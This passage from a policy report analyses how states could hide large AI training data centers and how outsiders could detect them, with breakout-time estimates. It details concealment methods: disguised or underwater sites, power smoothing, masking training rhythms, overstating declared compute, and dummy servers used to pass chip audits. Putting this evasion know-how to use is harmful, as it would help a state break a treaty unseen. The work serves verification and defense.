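The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large data centers from images alone, because the buildings may look too ordinary. Epoch AI's searches usually start with news, company statements or permits. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched images of the county and found freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana. A cheating state would publish nothing, but analysts could learn what its designs look like from its legal data centers.

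Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported that the project covered 13 large American sites, with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its coverage had reached 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the rest is not hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites and covers the United States best. Strider, a private intelligence firm, has identified 207 AI data centers with Chinese owners, 106 of them operating. Few of the owners in either survey were trying to hide, so these figures are weak evidence of how many secret sites the same methods would find.

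Software could search much faster. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, on data centers of different sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

The paper does not give the number of larger sites, which affects how much a perfect score means. If there were 20, a classifier that finds only 86 percent of such sites would still find all of them one time in twenty. The sample also consisted of already known sites, which are probably easier to recognize than disguised ones.

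Koopmanschap and Barten also give no rate of false alarms. If a country had five million commercial and industrial buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000, analysts would have 500 false alarms to check. The Federation's doubts are compatible with Clymer's result, because sorting known sites is much easier than searching a country.

### Why 10 megawatts matters

Koopmanschap and Barten explain the classifier's results by the cooling that each size of site needs.

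| Size of site | Typical outdoor cooling | How common it is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters, but only 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents, 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Ordinary on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
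| 100 H100-equivalents, 0.1 MW | Small condensers beside a 12-meter container | Similar air conditioners on 43% of US commercial buildings |

A 10 MW cluster fits into about 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers looks out of place beside a building that small. A state could avoid this by putting the cluster in a building ten times larger, where cooling towers are normal.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most unconcealed sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 to 100 MW, though they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on Clymer's work alone and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

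### Estimating power by counting fans

Once analysts have found a data center, they can estimate its size from the cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI identifies the type of equipment, counts the units, and measures features such as the number and diameter of the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of commercial products turns these measurements into cooling capacity. The rest is arithmetic:

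IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × 1.2 to 1.4

The cooling overhead accounts for the additional heat from power supplies and lights. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit document listed almost exactly the same capacity.

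The specifications suggest that an estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, but Epoch AI's results have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of other estimates for the same sites. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4, so a site estimated at 100 MW would usually have between 71 and 140 MW. The error could be larger at a new kind of site because Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the data it checked the model against.

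The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. At a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. One of Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power, but a state could use it for older chips.

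### Telling whether a site is running

Thermal images can show whether a finished building is in use. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data center at Vineland that was supposed to start in October 2025. Cooling units were in place across the roof but were uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded the building was not yet running. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, and its account demonstrates the method but does not test it.

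The HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, takes thermal images at 3.5 meters per pixel. That should be sharp enough to pick out a warm building, but the Federation of American Scientists lists thermal images of data centers as a subject for future work.

Ordinary satellite photographs sometimes also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* concludes that one building was operating because its cooling tower fans left colored streaks in the image. Satellite cameras often record each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving fan blade appears in several places. The streaks appear only once the machines start, so they help outsiders respond sooner to a running project but give no warning during construction.

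### Sites underwater, underground or disguised as factories

A state could also try to hide its cooling by putting data centers underwater. Teague and colleagues assessed whether outsiders could find a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW of power and sit in 75 to 100 sealed pods at a depth of about 35 meters. No such cluster exists, but a partly submerged data center near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

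Once in place, the pods would be very hard to find. The sea would carry away the heat, and a current faster than 0.17 meters per second would keep surface warming below 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. In calm water the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so a lake or sheltered bay would be a bad choice.

The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and underwater microphones could probably detect the hum from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The microphones would need to be inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar hum, so analysts would still need sonar images to identify the pods.

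Construction would be easier to spot. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the heavy power cables such a site would need. Most of these ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can look for any that stop broadcasting. Repairs during a long training run would also bring ships back to the same place.

These ships are another reason Teague and colleagues expect a state to prefer an underground or disguised site on land. An underground site could pass as a mine during construction, and technicians could reach the machines. A disguised industrial site needs even less work. Its equipment arrives in ordinary shipments, its staff look like any other workers, and there may be little construction to photograph. Teague and colleagues accept that both land options might be easier to detect than underwater pods once they are running. They analyzed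 only the underwater site in detail, so their ranking, though sensible, is a judgment.

An underground site still has to release its heat, through vents or into water. A river flowing at 1,000 cubic meters a second would warm by only about 0.02 °C if it absorbed 100 MW, so analysts would be unlikely to notice. Ground sensors could pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, but someone would have to place them near the site, and the state could dampen the vibrations.

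### What a power meter can show

At a known data center, inspectors could put their own meter on the incoming power cable. This would help them check that a declared site only runs finished AI models (inference) and does not train new ones, but it would not reveal a hidden site.

AI training makes a data center's power use rise and fall in a pattern that a meter can detect. About once a second, thousands of chips finish a calculation and exchange results, and power use drops by roughly 30 percent during the exchange. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data center's power use and wrote a program that tracks this pattern as it speeds up or slows down. With five minutes of readings, the program caught at least 96 percent of training runs and raised a false alarm in 1 percent of cases. It needs at least two readings a second, so it would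 not work with monthly readings like those at Hawesville.

They also tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the work per step was effective, and the strongest form hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the program still caught 87 percent of such runs. In an experiment with a small language model, this strategy also needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

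Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, and their program could raise a false alarm over other work with a regular cycle. An operator could also use batteries to smooth the power load, as xAI did in Memphis for other reasons. Inspectors would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips, which requires much more access.

Using the same kind of meter to measure how much computing took place is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy needed for each operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. An operator can therefore run the declared work with as little energy as possible, claim that it used more, and put the difference toward hidden work.

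The tests used Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and measured hidden computing as a share of what the machine could do if it ran the declared kind of work full time. The test schedule hid at least 41 percent, and the theoretical worst case was 116 percent. The share can exceed 100 percent because hidden work in a simpler number format may run twice as fast.

Extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, reduced the worst case to 5.9 percent. If the same share held for a declared site with 100,000 H100s, the operator could still complete a hidden 10²⁵ FLOP run in about twenty days. Power meters would therefore need to be combined with other checks, especially under an agreement with a low limit.

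### Records, insiders and inspections

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that other countries can use alone from methods that need the suspected state's consent. The table combines some of its examples with those of Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Method | Earliest stage at which it could help | Consent needed | Way around it |
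|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Earthworks | No | Reuse a building or build underground |
| Thermal images | Start of computing | No, except from aircraft | Release the heat into water |
| Grid and fuel data | Connection or first use | Yes, unless spies obtain the data | Generate power on site |
| Intercepted communications | Planning | No | Disconnect the site from outside networks |
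| Whistleblowers | Planning | No | Use few staff and watch them |
| Challenge inspection | Any stage, once there is an address | Yes, in the agreement | Delay or limit access |

Grid records can show a new load but not its purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and US officials have counted 137 large Bitcoin mines in the United States. Paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also use power around the clock.

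Fuel data have the same weakness. A 100 MW site that makes its own power burns about 600,000 cubic meters of gas a day. That would be obvious at a supposed warehouse, but it would add only about a tenth to the gas use of a neighboring 1,000 MW power station. Grid and fuel data are most useful when combined with images, because a building that looks like a warehouse should not use as much power as a steel mill.

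Intercepting a site's data traffic would probably reveal little, because the chips exchange most of their data inside the building. Messages between the officials and companies planning the project could reveal much more, and much earlier. Public information is not enough to estimate how often intelligence agencies would obtain these messages.

An insider can say where a site is and explain what it is, which no other method reliably does. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying informants, as American financial regulators do. In 2018, three whistleblowers together received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customer funds at the investment bank Merrill Lynch, which had agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016. Money is less persuasive to someone who fears prison or cannot contact the outside world, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews. Small sites have fewer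 people who might talk.

In a challenge inspection, one party demands access to a suspicious site at short notice. An inspector inside the building could probably recognize racks of AI servers within minutes, but the parties would have to limit how often they used this right. At seven inspections a year, the number the United States requested in 1963, checking the 500 falsely flagged buildings in the earlier example would take about 70 years. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention used its right to short-notice inspections in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may hesitate to make an accusation that could turn out to be wrong.

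### How long each step would take

Outsiders who identify the site still have to convince other governments. An intelligence agency may be sure of its conclusion but refuse to show its evidence because doing so could expose an informant. Commercial satellite images are easier to share, but they rarely show what is inside a building. If the agreement guarantees inspections, the accused state has to open the building or refuse, and refusing would make other governments more suspicious. Without guaranteed inspections, the argument could last for years, as it did over Syria.

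The table gives rough estimates for a 100 MW site in a large country whose government is hiding it. They assume that other parties search continuously, have good commercial images and can demand inspections.

| Type of site | Analysts notice something | Analysts identify a probable AI data center | Other governments accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New building on open ground | 3 to 6 months after the decision | 8 to 18 months, perhaps 12 | 2 to 6 months later |
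| Converted building | 6 to 18 months after the decision | 9 to 36 months, perhaps 18 | 3 to 12 months later |

The third column is the best match for D in the warning-time formula. Time spent convincing other governments belongs to the response.

The estimate for a new building comes mostly from two projects. xAI had computers running at Colossus 2 less than eight months after it began clearing land, so its outdoor equipment must have been visible by about the sixth or seventh month. In Ajman, workers were still finishing the roof 13 months after the site's perimeter appeared, and the cooling equipment probably came several months later. The estimate also includes a month or two for planning before earthworks begin and about a month for analysts to recognize what they see.

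The estimate for a converted building is closer to a guess. In Memphis, residents noticed the turbines within two months, but they lived nearby and could complain freely. Bhutan's mines stayed secret for about three years, and an official in Jiangxi disguised one for about four. Nobody was enforcing an AI agreement in those cases, so a determined search should find a site sooner. But there would be few visible changes to find if the state reused an industrial building and its existing cooling. Turbines or new cooling towers outside would move the likely detection date toward the lower end of the range.

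These estimates don't apply to much smaller sites. At 10 MW, analysts might recognize a new building with its own cooling towers, but they would have little chance of spotting a cluster inside a working factory. Detection would then depend mainly on insiders or intercepted messages, and might come only after the training run had finished, if at all.

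## Estimated breakout times for 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden megawatts

Finding a hidden site after 12 or 18 months is soon enough only if the state needs longer than that to build the site and train its model. The cases so far mostly show how fast a state could get electricity. A full schedule must also include time for the building, cooling, network and chips.

### Building, cooling and installation

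Phillips-Robins and colleagues based their US estimate on 20 large data centers that Epoch AI tracks. Sites with their own generators took an average of 13 months from the announcement or the start of construction to first operation, compared with 25 months for sites that waited for the grid. They used more cautious figures of 18 and 30 months, partly because grid queues have grown and partly because Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects. They also assumed another 12 months before a 100 MW site runs at full power.

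By contrast, SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which tracked 138 American projects by satellite, found that build times had shortened by five months. The figure excludes projects that had not broken ground, such as those stuck in a grid queue. A cheating government can skip the queue, so SynMax's trend is the more relevant one for a hidden site.

A government could not speed up the construction itself by much, because commercial builders already hurry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center about $550 million, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled.

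Epoch AI assumes that a data center will start running 150 days after satellite images show a finished roof, which allows time for the interior work, the racks and the network. An old factory already has a roof, so five months is a reasonable first guess for a conversion. xAI's first Memphis site took slightly less, 131 days from the first visible work to about 100,000 H100s.

Larger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates a wait of about half a year for a purchase of up to $1 billion in chips, one to two years for a data center, and two to three years for a very large data center or power plant. Epoch AI (2025) also found that companies can build gigawatt sites in two years or less.

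### Where the chips would come from

The smallest of the three sites would need about 10,000 H100-equivalents and the largest about a million.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "other" owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could trace much of this remainder. They judge, rather than calculate, that on the order of a million chips would still be unaccounted for, and elsewhere they give a range from hundreds of thousands to millions.

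The true number could be lower. Epoch AI says smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave probably make up the largest group of "other" owners, and these companies have no obvious reason to hide. In April 2026 Epoch AI also corrected an error in how it counted Oracle's chips, which had inflated the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents. That is as large as the entire unaccounted stock Koopmanschap and Barten estimate, and it is unclear from their paper whether they used the corrected data.

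Smuggling shows how many chips can change hands in secret. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is the average of two estimates, one based on indictments and news reports about chips that left legal channels, and the other on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells.

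Publicly alleged cases of diversion add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the total, Epoch AI assumes that prosecutors and journalists discover about a quarter of all diversion, a figure based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true share could be from 10 to 80 percent, and this is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate.

Two cases account for most of the alleged total. In one, prosecutors say employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of equipment, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company. The employees allegedly passed audits by showing dummy equipment, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centers.

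The Supermicro case also shows how slowly such schemes come to light. Prosecutors say $510 million of the servers reached China in April and May 2025. The arrests came about ten months later, in March 2026. American officials had put a hold on shipments to the front company well before the arrests, but the public did not know.

Most smuggled chips are not in secret data centers. Chinese law does not forbid selling them, and many dealers handle only dozens or hundreds at a time. The chips are hidden from American officials but not from China's government, which could buy or seize them. Collecting 100,000 in one place would take time, and many dealers and former owners could reveal it. Some of these chips may be among the million that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot place, so the two figures should not be added.

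Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the total stock grew as fast, it would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The chip company Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. If the stock kept growing at this rate and the same share stayed unaccounted for, an agreement that began a year later would start with about 2.5 times as many missing chips.

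China could also use its own chips, but it makes few of them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

### Schedules for the three sizes

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many megawatts a month a state could add in secret. The schedules here are therefore new estimates based on the cases and building times above, and no outside expert has checked them.

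The table gives the months from the decision until the whole site is computing. A state that starts from nothing has no site, no chips set aside and no equipment on order. A prepared state has chosen its site, vetted its workers, and stored the chips, generators, transformers, cooling and network equipment, but has not started building.

| Hidden power | Starting point | Converted industrial site | Mobile generation | New grid connection |
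|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | From nothing | 7–12 | 7–14 | 9–18 |
| 10 MW | Prepared | 2–5 | 2–6 | 4–10 |
| 100 MW | From nothing | 8–20 | 9–24 | 14–36 |
| 100 MW | Prepared | 4–8 | 5–10 | 8–18 |
| 1,000 MW | From nothing | 16–30 | 18–36 | 24–42 |
| 1,000 MW | Prepared | 12–24 | 14–26 | 18–30 |

For 10 MW, buying the chips takes longest, at half a year. Installing them takes another month, for a total of seven months. A prepared state skips the purchase and needs at most the five months that Epoch AI allows for interior work.

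At 100 MW, the range for a prepared state using a converted building comes from xAI's two Memphis sites. A state starting from nothing needs about four more months at the low end, to find a site and place orders. Its high end is close to the 20 months that TeraWulf expects to need at Hawesville. Mobile generation adds time for the gas pipe and the cables. Its high estimate is the 18 months given by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, plus half of their 12-month period for reaching full power. The low estimate for a new grid connection is the 11 months that xAI's substation took, plus three months for planning and tests.

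The 1,000 MW estimates rely heavily on Colossus 2, which reached about that size 16 months after land clearing began. Converting old smelters would probably take two or three of them, since Hawesville has only 480 MW. The sites would need fast links to train one model together, and outsiders would have several places to find.

The high estimates don't include the three-to-five-year wait for new large turbines because they assume that the state takes generators from its own power companies or buys used ones. Scher and Thiergart mention aircraft carrier reactors as another source. On some carriers, these produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a navy might be able to supply a 100 MW site without gas deliveries or hot exhaust stacks.

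A prepared state that converts industrial sites would thus add 2 to 5 MW a month for the 10 MW project, 12 to 25 for the 100 MW project and 42 to 83 for the 1,000 MW project. Building openly at a single site is not much faster. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* projects that a data center in Inner Mongolia will grow from 221 to 700 MW of IT power by the third quarter of 2027, or around 50 MW a month.

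The smuggling estimate gives a similar rate by a different method. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, or 40,000 a month, which would use about 40 MW. The 90 percent range is 16 to 107 MW a month. These chips went to many buyers, so this estimate is closer to a ceiling for a single project in a country that has to smuggle its chips.

### Breakout times

Adding the training times already given produces the breakout times below. They use the middle of each range for a converted site.

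| Hidden power | Starting point | Site running after | Breakout at 10²⁵ FLOP | Breakout at 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | From nothing | 9.5 months | 10.5 months | 8.7 years |
| 10 MW | Prepared | 3.5 months | 4.5 months | 8.2 years |
| 100 MW | From nothing | 14 months | 14 months | 23.5 months |
| 100 MW | Prepared | 6 months | 6 months | 15.5 months |
| 1,000 MW | From nothing | 23 months | 23 months | 24 months |
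| 1,000 MW | Prepared | 18 months | 18 months | 19 months |

A smaller site can give a faster breakout because it takes less time to build. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, the smallest site is the fastest. If the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, a prepared state finishes sooner with 100 MW than with 1,000 MW, because the larger site saves more than eight months of training but takes a year longer to build. A 300 MW site would need about three months for the training run, so it would beat the 100 MW site only if the state could build the site within 12 months.

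A state that wanted many large runs, as in the covert project in *AI 2040: Plan A*, would still prefer the bigger site. It would also gain more from starting construction early, since each later run would use the same buildings.

### One case step by step

Consider a prepared state that puts 100 MW of computers into a closed smelter, under an agreement that bans training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP.

1. The site has 100 MW ÷ 1 kilowatt = 100,000 H100-equivalents.
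2. Together they deliver 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
3. The run takes 10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 25 million seconds, which is 289 days, so R = 9.5 months.
4. The site is ready after 4 to 8 months, so C = 6 in the middle.
5. The breakout time is 6 + 9.5 = 15.5 months.
6. Outsiders identify a converted building as an AI data center after perhaps 18 months, so D = 18.
7. Warning time = 6 + 9.5 − 18 = −2.5 months.

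A negative warning time means the run ends before anyone identifies the site, here by 2.5 months. If the state had started from nothing, C would be 14 months and the warning time would be 5.5 months. That might still be too short, because other governments could need 3 to 12 months just to accept the evidence.

### What changes the result

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Warning time |
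|---|---|
| None | −2.5 months |
| Site ready after 4 or 8 months | −4.5 or −0.5 |
| Identified after 9 or 36 months | +6.5 or −20.5 |
| Half as many chips, or 20 percent utilization | +7 |
| Huawei chips on the same 100 MW | +12 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP is enough | −11 |

The detection date affects the estimate most and is also the least reliable input. Uncertainty about the detection date changes the estimate by 27 months, while uncertainty about building speed changes it by only four.

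The detection date may also depend on the construction date, which the table ignores. Suppose analysts recognize the site only by its heat and its running fans, four months after it starts. D is then C + 4, and C cancels out of the formula:

Warning time = C + 9.5 − (C + 4) = 5.5 months

The state gains nothing by building faster in this case. At 1,000 MW the run takes only one month, so it would finish three months before the same four-month delay ended. Fast building helps a cheater when the timing of detection doesn't depend on how fast it builds, as with a yearly inspection or an informant who speaks up after a year.

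Training time also depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, or 2.1 kilowatts each. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other losses, 100 MW of facility power would run only about 32,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents of this kind, and the run would take about 24 months even with 40,000. An agreement that kept foreign chips out of China's hidden sites would more than double the training time at any given power.

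A state short of chips could also start small and add more as they arrive. If it received 40,000 H100-equivalents a month, the median pace of smuggling in 2025, and put each batch to work at once, it would complete 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven months. By then it would have about 280,000 H100-equivalents drawing 280 MW. Waiting to accumulate a million before starting would take 25 months. This estimate assumes that a single site gets every smuggled chip and that engineers can keep enlarging a running cluster. Even so, it suggests that a state that relies on smuggling has little use for 1,000 MW, at least for its first run.

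The assumption about how much computing a harmful model needs is the most dangerous one to get wrong. If the model needs only 10²⁶ FLOP, the run at 100 MW takes 29 days, and the state has the model 11 months before anyone identifies the site. The state would have broken the duty to declare the data center or get a license, but not a ban set at 10²⁷ FLOP. At the current pace of improvement in training methods, the requirement could fall to 10²⁶ FLOP in just over two years.

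### Rules that would add warning time

A useful rule has to slow the building, slow the training or make detection earlier. For the smelter case, the cheapest improvement is probably to have each party declare every industrial site with a large grid connection, including closed ones, and have inspectors visit unannounced twice a year. If a conversion became obvious from inside the building by its second month, inspectors would find it by the eighth month at the latest. Warning time would then be 15.5 − 8 = 7.5 months instead of −2.5.

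The list would also shorten disputes. An undeclared conversion would itself be a violation, so other governments could act without first proving that the computers inside were training a forbidden model. Setting the threshold is difficult. At 50 MW the list might be short enough for inspectors to cover, but at 10 MW it would include many ordinary factories. A state could also spread its computers over many sites below the threshold, though that would make a large training run slower and harder.

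Reports on turbines and transformers would mainly help detect large projects that lack a grid connection. At xAI's pace, installing enough turbines for a 1,000 MW site takes about a year, so other parties could learn of the purchases long before the last turbine started. A 100 MW site would need too few turbines to stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power would make private generators common.

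Controlling chips would constrain every route. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the parties tracked all new chips from the factory, inspectors would only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began. They consider such tracking feasible because so few companies carry out the key steps in production. ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC makes almost all the advanced chips. If any of these steps escaped control, the parties could halt production.

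Limiting the number of hidden chips also sets a minimum training time, however much power a state has. If no state could hide more than 40,000 H100-equivalents, a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take at least two years. The million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot account for are 25 times that number, but they would be spread over many owners and countries. The limit would therefore give little protection until the parties had found most of the existing chips, and each month of negotiation would add more chips to find.

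Inspectors would also need to check chips more carefully than the Supermicro auditors did. A server full of dummy parts looks real from the aisle, so they would have to switch on a random sample and read each chip's identity. Comparing totals also helps. Someone found the gap at Megaspeed by comparing its imports with the chips in its data centers, and customs records can reveal larger patterns. Epoch AI notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

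None of these rules would do much about a state that filled a warehouse with chips before it signed, because it would have finished buying and the parties would have no record of the chips. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work could start with little preparation, whereas monitoring devices in or beside the chips need years more research to stop a determined state from getting around them. An informant could reveal the warehouse before the state decides to use it, which would lengthen the warning by the whole building time. But Baker and colleagues also say that nobody knows how well such programs would work against a government, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.
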